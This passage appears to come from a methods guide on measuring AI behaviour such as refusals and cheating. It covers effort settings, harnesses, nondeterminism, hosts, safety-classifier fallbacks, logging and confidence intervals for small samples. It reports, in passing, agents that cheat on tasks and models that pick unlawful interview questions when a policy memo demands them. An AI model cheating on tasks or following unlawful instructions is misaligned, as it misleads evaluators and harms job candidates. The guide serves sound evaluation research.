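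Interactions also show up in behaviour. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, asked models to pick 25 job interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 are unlawful to ask under US employment law. Some prompts included a memo from a hiring manager who wanted to know about candidates' private lives, and others a company policy that made such topics mandatory. The figures below are the average share of unlawful questions among those the model picked, over 100 runs per cell:

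| Model and memo | Thinking off | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, manager | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, manager | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, manager | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

Under the policy memo, low-effort thinking clearly increased the number of unlawful questions Gemini and Qwen picked. Under the manager's memo, Gemini's average fell, but when Nghiem and colleagues compared the runs in pairs, they found no consistent decrease. Sonnet's rise under the policy memo is also uncertain, and its temperature changed from 0 to 1 when thinking was turned on.

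The thinking settings in this table don't match across models either. "Off" meant no reasoning for Qwen but a request for at most one reasoning token for Gemini, and the researchers could not confirm that Gemini stayed within that limit. Under the policy memo, going from low to high doubled Gemini's reasoning tokens but raised Qwen's by only 11%. With so small an increase, Qwen's nearly identical results at low and high don't show whether its behaviour depends on how long it reasons.

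The effect of reasoning effort on verdicts also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs at default effort and at high effort. The model reasoned roughly four times as much at high effort, but its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at both levels. Ten verdicts changed, and the changes cancelled out. On another sample, agreement for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at extra-high effort.

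These comparisons suggest reporting a separate effect for each model, with its own uncertainty. Showing that two models' effects differ takes considerably more data than measuring either effect alone.

### When the harness causes the difference

If one vendor's agent cheats more often than another's, and each ran in its own vendor's coding tool, or harness, the tools might account for the whole difference. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Several of the differences between vendors and effort levels described above are smaller than that.

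A harness can even reverse the apparent effect of thinking. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 50 OSWorld tasks in two harnesses, a simple one that calls the model directly and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 61.8% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Codex | 75.6% | 67.6% | 79.6% |

Going from low to medium effort raised Luna's score by 14 points in the direct harness and lowered it by 8 in Codex. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so some of this may be chance. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 91.6% in four of five runs at low effort and 87.6% in the other. If Luna varies about as much, the 14-point rise is probably real, but the 8-point fall needs a repeat run to confirm it.

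Harnesses also affect cost comparisons. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran the same model on the same tasks in three coding harnesses. Before any work on the task, each call carried about 17,100 tokens of fixed text in Claude Code, 7,600 in OpenCode and 1,400 in mini-SWE-agent. The savings from lower effort also vary by harness. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), the same method of controlling effort cut costs by about 75% in a harness that used heavy reasoning by default and by about 19% in Claude Code.

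Sometimes the effort setting never reaches the model. Epoch AI found that when it requested GPT-OSS-120B on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the correct effort level didn't get through, and all three levels performed the same. A researcher who used only that route might have concluded that thinking makes no difference.

Putting every model in the same harness removes some of these problems. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*, which presents the project's current rankings, says every model gets the same harness with a single tool for running commands. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for testing how much a model can do. A shared harness may still suit one vendor's models better than another's. The most convincing check is to repeat at least part of the comparison in a second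 harness and see whether the difference between models remains.

### Vendor defaults or full effort curves

The best argument for vendor defaults is that customers get them when they send a request without an effort setting. Defaults also leave researchers less room to choose, perhaps unconsciously, the setting that produces the more striking result. They are a sensible place to start for a question such as "Which of these models is more likely to refuse my customers' requests?", as long as the study records each default level. They are a poor basis for claims about thinking, because a difference between Astra at medium and Opus at high could come from the models, the levels or both.

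The alternative is to test each model at every level and report the whole curve. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, did this with 210 data-analysis tasks set in a simulated food delivery company. These are the average scores, out of 100, for four of their 14 models:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
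| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |

Sonnet 5.5 ties with GPT-6 Sol at low effort and with the much stronger Astra at extra-high, a change that a comparison at a single effort level would miss. Opus leads Astra by 7.7 points at extra-high, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.7. At low effort, Astra leads Opus by 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much. If a study also publishes the cost and time of each result, readers can match the models in whichever way suits their question.

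Even a curve across effort levels can mislead if some of its points are the same setting under different names. According to Tomitsuka and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high, Kimi K3 treats medium as high, and GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high. Someone who tested GLM at low, medium and high would have run one configuration three times, and might wrongly conclude that effort level has little effect on its behaviour.

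The other drawback is the price. The *Argo-Bench* experiment cost $14,502 in model fees and $6,160 in database queries to test 47 combinations of model and effort, with only one run per task at each setting. On one fraud task, at low and high effort, Astra stopped payments to all ten fraudulent groups and to no innocent businesses, but it did not achieve this at medium or extra-high effort. Tomitsuka and colleagues warn against reading much into such a pattern, since a second run at each level might give different results.

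A small study of refusals or cheating usually doesn't have the budget for both a full curve and enough repeats. It would do better to test each model at its default and at one clearly different level, confirm from the token counts that the amount of reasoning changed, and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts and runs. *TaxoBench* tested each model at its lowest and highest settings and compared each model only with itself, because the settings were so unequal.

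## Why the same request gives different results on different runs, hosts and days

Suppose the researchers in the invented study send their question about cleaning products to one configuration on Monday and get a list of gases. On Thursday they send the same request and get a refusal. The software may have drawn different tokens, the servers may have rounded their sums differently, or the vendor may have changed the system without changing the model's name. With enough runs, the effects of random draws and rounding average out, but the effect of a vendor's change doesn't, because Monday's and Thursday's runs then measure two different systems.

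### Random draws

How much sampling changes the result depends partly on how many reasonable answers a question has. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) tested questions with many reasonable answers. They gave eight frontier models the same 100 customer-support records and asked for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three pain points, or the top feature requests. They requested ten answers to each question from each model, at the vendors' default settings.

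To compare two answers, they counted the themes that appeared in both. Two differently worded themes counted as the same if a separate model rated their names similar enough. They call the resulting measure theme churn:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

M is the number of matching themes, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. These are the averages over all pairs of runs:

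| Model | Valid answers, of 30 | Theme churn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 |

About 38% of themes matched between two runs of Fable 5, the steadiest model, and about 12% matched for Gemini. When a theme appeared in both runs, the number of records the model assigned to it differed by 8% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

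The churn figures depend on how strictly the names have to match. In a second batch of Fable runs on the same records, churn was 0.36 with loose matching, 0.55 at the study's chosen standard and 0.81 with strict matching. The first batch gave 0.62 at the chosen standard, so the measure is noisy, and Fable's lead of 0.09 over GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that Fable is steadier.

Bagal and colleagues also tested a production system that looks up categories assigned to the records before anyone asks a question. On 1,000 records, this system had a churn of 0.10 with Claude Opus 4.8, against 0.77 when the same model worked from the records alone. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from inventing new categories on every run. The study did not measure accuracy, and fixed categories can be wrong in the same way every time. Still, the result is a good reason for a study of verdicts to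 define the possible verdicts in advance.

The models ran on hosted services, so these figures may include some variation from rounding as well as from sampling.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Even at temperature zero, the same request can bring different answers. To compute the probabilities, a model adds up long lists of numbers, and the hardware rounds as it goes. A common 16-bit number format, BF16, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

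- **Small numbers first:** 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- **Large number second:** 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the 32-bit format FP32, which has much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

The order of the additions can change with the load on the server. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. A customer can't see or control how many other requests are in the batch.

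Yuan and colleagues give the more common explanation that a chip runs many calculations in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got an identical result every time, but it got different results when it processed the same row of numbers alone and then as part of a large batch. Batch size could also explain the differences Yuan and colleagues found, since it was one of the things they varied.

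### How one token redirects a long answer

Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different setup, at the same point in the same answer, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two setups therefore produced different words, and the answers diverged from there.

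A reasoning model is more exposed to this because it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that near-ties are common in reasoning models. To measure the effect on scores, they ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems:

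| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, only slightly more than the non-reasoning Qwen model's 0.83. Yet in BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Evidently most of the changes didn't affect whether the final answer was right, or they cancelled out over 500 problems. They have much less chance to cancel out in a study of refusals that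 uses a handful of prompts.

Rounding also changed how long the models reasoned. On AIME in BF16, answers to the same problem varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for the Qwen-based reasoning model and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a tight output limit, that variation could determine whether a run finishes or returns a blank answer.

Rounding matters less when researchers sample at an ordinary temperature and average over many runs. At temperature 0.7, the same reasoning model's average AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across six BF16 settings when each average covered 16 runs, and 0.37 points with 64 runs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that 16-bit arithmetic may require substantially more runs, but their results are mixed, since FP32 had the larger spread with 64 runs, at 0.74 points. A tiny change in the probabilities mostly produces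 another draw from nearly the same distribution, as repeated sampling does anyway. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for a study that relies on a single run at temperature zero, but probably a minor one when estimating a behavioural rate from many sampled runs.

### Identical answers and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with thinking off, and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

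Both continuations are true, and the 80 wordings don't represent 80 different behaviours. A refusal would be just as stable if the model strongly favoured it. If a configuration gives "Never" a 70% probability as its first word and "I" 30%, rounding won't change which is more likely. But if the two are nearly tied, server traffic could determine whether the model refuses.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. This uses 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

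These are 2025 results on open models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open models, had deterministic modes that still slowed them noticeably. OpenAI provided a `seed` setting and a `system_fingerprint` field that helps users track changes on its servers, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. Users of the newest closed models have less control, since vendors often tell them to leave out even the temperature setting.

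Joshi and colleagues argue that identical outputs are the wrong goal, because a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers and a test that always produces the same one will miss responses that are rare but dangerous. The argument is strong for behavioural rates, since even fairly common refusals can disappear at temperature zero. A study of refusals needs what they call distributional reproducibility, where single answers may differ but the refusal rate stays the same when someone repeats the runs. Determinism is still useful for debugging, because any change in the output must then come from something the researcher changed.

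### Hosts that serve the same weights differently

Averaging over more runs works only if every run reaches the same system. With open-weight models, this depends on the host. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems, 32 times per host, with effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces the median scores:

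| Host | First results | Update of 20 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Fireworks, Novita and three others | 93.3% | Cerebras, Fireworks and Novita still at 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not in the chart |

CompactifAI advertises compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its score. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Azure's score rose by 13 points after Microsoft fixed this. Before the fix, a researcher comparing "high" on Azure with "high" on Cerebras would have measured a difference in effort and attributed it to the host.

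Nobody had explained Amazon's score at the time. Epoch AI found that the effort level failed to reach this model on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, which suggests a similar cause but doesn't establish one. The fall from 83.3% to 80.0% between the two charts equals one problem out of 30, so it may be noise.

Willison points out that tool use is especially vulnerable to such differences, because each model learns specific conventions for calling tools and a host may not implement them exactly. An agent that fails a task for this reason might look less capable than it is, or more honest than it is if the tool that failed was the one it would have used to cheat. OpenAI has since published a compatibility test that hosts and their customers can run.

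Closed models also vary by host. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each with its own optimizations. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three, but a fault on one kind of chip may not affect the others.

### When a different model answers

A vendor can also pass a request to another model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. In the company's apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A flagged request sent through the API returns a refusal unless the developer has asked for a fallback to another model.

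The question about cleaning products is a chemistry question. If the classifier flagged it, researchers using the app would record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable's, while researchers using the API would record a refusal. Each group could repeat its test many times and get the same misleading result.

The average of under 5% also hides large differences between subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallback turned on, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. Without fallback, refusals counted as failures, and the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. These scores describe what customers get in each setup,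 but neither describes Fable 5 alone. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other subjects, turning fallback on or off changed the score by only 0.22 points.

Agents can switch models partway through a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the response, so someone who read only the transcripts would have credited all of the work to Fable.

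Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Opus 5 now takes over flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of frontier models, and Opus 4.8 those about offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either. Two other details affect comparisons:

- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so an agent can trigger a switch on content that the researcher never wrote.
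- Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. For a time, the same question might have brought different responses on different hosts.

On the API, a fallback can also affect later requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after a conversation falls back, requests that continue it may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic recognizes the conversation by a code computed from its text, so fresh runs of an identical prompt might match too, although the documentation doesn't discuss this case. If they did, one refusal could determine which model answered the next several runs, and those runs would not be independent. A researcher can avoid this by leaving fallback off.

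For a short time, even careful records would not have shown when one of Fable 5's safeguards was active. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's launch documentation, which says the safeguard limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models, without switching models or telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic had walked back the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. A tester who asked about training infrastructure on launch day could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness of the model.

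### Changes and faults under one name

A fixed snapshot doesn't protect a study from changes in the harness around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the coding agent in March and April 2026. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at default settings on four dates that spring would have tested these configurations:

| Date | Default effort | Other changes |
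| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | high | none |
| 1 April | medium | a bug repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for over an hour |
| 18 April | high | a new instruction limits the length of replies |
| 1 May | high | none |

The model's name stayed the same throughout, and the API was unaffected. When Anthropic later tested the length instruction on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Customers had complained about quality since early March, but the company's own use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

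Server faults can also affect API requests. In August and September 2025, three bugs affected Claude at overlapping times. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It misrouted 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If nine runs had been sent in that hour, each with an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one being misrouted would have been 1 − 0.84⁹, or about 79%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug could affect nearly all of a long conversation. On Amazon Bedrock, the same bug peaked at 0.18% of requests.

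Another bug, closer to the rounding problem, affected Anthropic's software for Google chips. The software used a shortcut to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes it could return completely wrong results, even dropping the most likely token. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier version of the software had sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, the only setting that should always pick it.

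Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the 2025 problems. This addresses the suspicion that vendors deliberately weaken their models at busy times, but only for Anthropic. A bug would still distort a small comparison run on 31 August in the same way as a deliberate change.

Vendors' status pages sometimes report a problem while it is happening. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation covering three of the company's API services. The first notice gave no cause and no estimate of how many requests were affected. A researcher with GPT-6.1 Sol runs from that day would have reason to repeat them, but not to assume they were wrong.

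Silent changes to a model by its vendor are harder to show. Seki repeated an experiment on a moral dilemma after seven days, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of them, Claude Haiku 3.5, was no longer available. The other five had shifted towards the restrained answer, four of them completely, without the system prompt that had previously produced it. Seki concludes that safety behaviour can change silently under the same model identifier. This is possible, but three competing vendors would have had to make similar changes within a week. A difference in how the two tests presented the dilemma or scored the answers seems at least as likely, so the result justifies looking for silent updates but is not evidence that one occurred.

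Sometimes nobody can repeat a test because the model is unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its release and restored it later. Anyone who resumed testing then had to consider whether the safeguards had changed.

### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

Researchers can look for a change themselves by sending a fixed set of short control prompts at the start and end of a study. The prompts should have several acceptable answers, because a question that always gets the same answer can't reveal a small shift in the probabilities. "Name a colour, in one word" works well and costs little to run.

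Suppose an endpoint replies "blue" in 120 of 200 runs on the first day and in 90 of 200 on the last. If nothing had changed, both days' runs would come from the same distribution, and the best estimate of the share of "blue" would be 210 of 400, or 52.5%. The standard error of the difference between the two days would be:

√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05

The observed difference is 0.15, about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in roughly one of every 370 comparisons. With ten control prompts, the researchers have ten opportunities for a false alarm, so they should require stronger evidence from any one prompt or use a single test that combines all ten.

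A clear difference shows that something changed, but the cause could be new weights, a different default effort level or an altered system prompt. A null result is even weaker evidence, because a vendor could change how a model handles dangerous chemicals without affecting its choice of colours. The control set should therefore include some prompts close to the behaviour under study.

The order of the runs also matters. If researchers run every standard configuration on Monday and every thinking configuration on Tuesday, a change overnight will look like an effect of thinking. Running the configurations in random order spreads such a change over all of them, so it still adds noise but is much less likely to create a false difference between them. Researchers need several runs of each prompt to separate that noise from real differences between prompts.

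### What to log for each run

A good record lets researchers find runs that a different model answered, or that fell within an incident the vendor disclosed only weeks later. The most useful entry is the name of the model that answered. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a comparison of three Claude models by the company Vanta, recommends taking this name from each response, since the model that answers may not be the one requested. The study recorded an identifier reported by the platform for two of its models. It had no such confirmation from the response for Opus 5, and lists this among its deviations.

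| Save with every run | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Date, time and time zone | Overlap with a vendor's incident or a change to the harness |
| Host and endpoint | Differences in hardware, serving software or classifiers |
| Model requested and model that answered | Fallbacks, and some aliases that point to a new snapshot |
| Every attempt, including fallbacks (`usage.iterations` at Anthropic) | Switches that leave no mark in the reply |
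| Thinking, speed and sampling settings as sent, with the number of reasoning tokens | Settings that the host or harness changed or ignored |
| System prompt, tools and harness version | Changes like those in Claude Code |
| Server fingerprint, if the vendor provides one | Changes to the serving system |
| Stop reason and refusal category | Blocked requests and replies cut off by a token limit |
| Complete response, including blanks and errors | Grading mistakes, which others can correct even after the model's retirement |

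The stop reason is especially important in a study of refusals. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns a normal response, not an error, with the stop reason "refusal". If the model writes that it can't help, the response will probably have the same stop reason as any other answer. Researchers who save only the text may confuse the two kinds of refusal, or record a blank where the classifier declined the request.

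The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, automatically records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks in each attempt at a task. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, but Inspect can report refusals as errors instead. On Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and warns the user, so the same configuration file can produce answers from Opus on Anthropic's API and refusals elsewhere.

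Researchers also need to decide, before they see the results, how to count runs in which a fallback model answered. Those runs belong in the main result if the study measures what customers experience, with fallback set as customers would have it. A study of how Fable 5 itself behaves should leave them out, but its result then covers only prompts that the classifiers allow through. Reporting both rates and the number of switched runs lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice.

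## What a handful of runs can show about one behaviour

In the invented study, vendor A's thinking configuration refused the question about cleaning products in all three runs. Even if we can confirm from the logs that the same model answered each time at the same settings, many different refusal rates could have produced this result. If the runs are independent and the true rate is 90%, all three runs end in refusal 73% of the time (0.9³). The figure is 34% at a true rate of 70%, about 13% at 50%, and under 3% at 30%. The result therefore makes a true rate of 30% hard to believe but leaves 50% plausible.

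A *95% interval* turns this reasoning into a range. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate, but researchers can't tell whether any particular one does.

### Three ways to calculate the interval

The usual formula starts from the observed rate p̂, which is the number of refusals x divided by the number of runs n:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

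The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much the observed rate would vary from one study to the next. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. For 10 refusals in 20 runs, the formula gives 50% plus or minus 22 percentage points.

For 3 refusals in 3 runs, 1 − p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean complete certainty after three runs. The formula estimates noise from the variation in the results, and three identical results have none. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that draws new samples from the observed results, fails in the same way because it has only refusals to draw from.

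The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It goes through every possible true rate p, works out how much noise that rate would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving for the two ends gives the formula below, where z is 1.96:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

With 3 refusals in 3 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the refusal rate is 71.9% plus or minus 28.1 points, or about 44% to 100%. When all n runs show the behaviour, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84).

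A Bayesian interval requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After x refusals in n runs, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 3 refusals in 3 runs, the probability that the true rate is below r is r⁴. Setting r⁴ to 2.5% and 97.5% gives an interval of about 40% to 99%. Unlike the other two, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior. The same distribution gives a 94% probability (1 − 0.5⁴) that the configuration refuses more than half the time.

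| Refusals | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | −20.0% to 86.7% | 6.1% to 79.2% | 6.8% to 80.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 43.9% to 100% | 39.8% to 99.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 71.5% to 99.8% |
| 10 of 20 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 29.8% to 70.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

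With 100 runs and a rate near 50%, the uncertainty is still about 10 percentage points either way, and the three methods give nearly the same interval. Their intervals differ more for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, both of which are common in studies of behaviour. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. For 180 successes in 180 attempts, the usual formula again gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%.

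The Wilson interval can also fall short of 95% coverage with three runs. If the true refusal rate is 6%, a single refusal puts the interval's lower end just above 6%, so the interval contains the true rate only if there are no refusals, which happens 83% of the time. Researchers who need at least 95% coverage at every true rate can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which spans 29% to 100% for three refusals in three runs.

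These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the researchers chose the configuration before seeing its results. Vendor A's thinking configuration stands out because it refused in all three of its runs. The study's 27 runs produced 9 refusals. If all nine configurations had a true refusal rate of one third, there would still be a 29% chance that at least one refused all three times.

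### The dispute over error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the usual formula in AI evaluations. The formula rests on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the observations. Miller, who wrote the paper at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and specifies that there must be "a large number of questions".

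In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the central limit theorem (CLT) formula for confidence intervals because newer benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions. They tested the formula on simulated data, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), and measured how often the interval contained the true rate (its *coverage*). At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their target even in the small samples.

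The formula does far worse with three runs. If every true rate is equally likely, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 refusals are equally likely. The formula gives an interval of zero width for 0 and 3, so its coverage can't be above 50%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides newer evidence from two kinds of test. One used artificial data with 12 true rates between 2% and 98%. The other drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true value.

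| Items | Usual formula, artificial data | Wilson, artificial data | Usual formula, real data | Wilson, real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The usual formula probably did worse on the artificial data because seven of the 12 true rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. With a true rate of 2%, for example, 15 runs contain no cases 74% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval from zero to zero.

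Miller is right about large benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works well with thousands of questions, and it extends easily to scores other than yes or no. Arawjo's real data show that it loses little accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions even at 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues are right about small samples and extreme rates. Wilson takes no more effort with standard software, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single behavioural rate unless the researchers prefer a Bayesian interval. Neither side recommends the bootstrap for simple rates. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues, like Arawjo, found that its intervals were too narrow in small samples.

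Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a sample size above which the usual formula is safe, and an older result supports them. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the usual interval's exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It was 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. When exactly one case occurs, the interval's upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 observations, which just includes the true rate, and 0.4997% with 592, which excludes it. This happens about 15% of the time, which accounts for the whole drop. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior.

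Reporting any interval would improve on current practice, since Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo's own software, evalstats, prints no interval for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible default for a tool, but readers learn more from "3 of 3, interval 44% to 100%" than from 100% alone.

### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose a configuration never cheats in 100 runs of a task. If its true cheating rate is p, the chance of no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce 100 clean runs at least 5% of the time is 2.95%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as about 3/n after n runs without a case.

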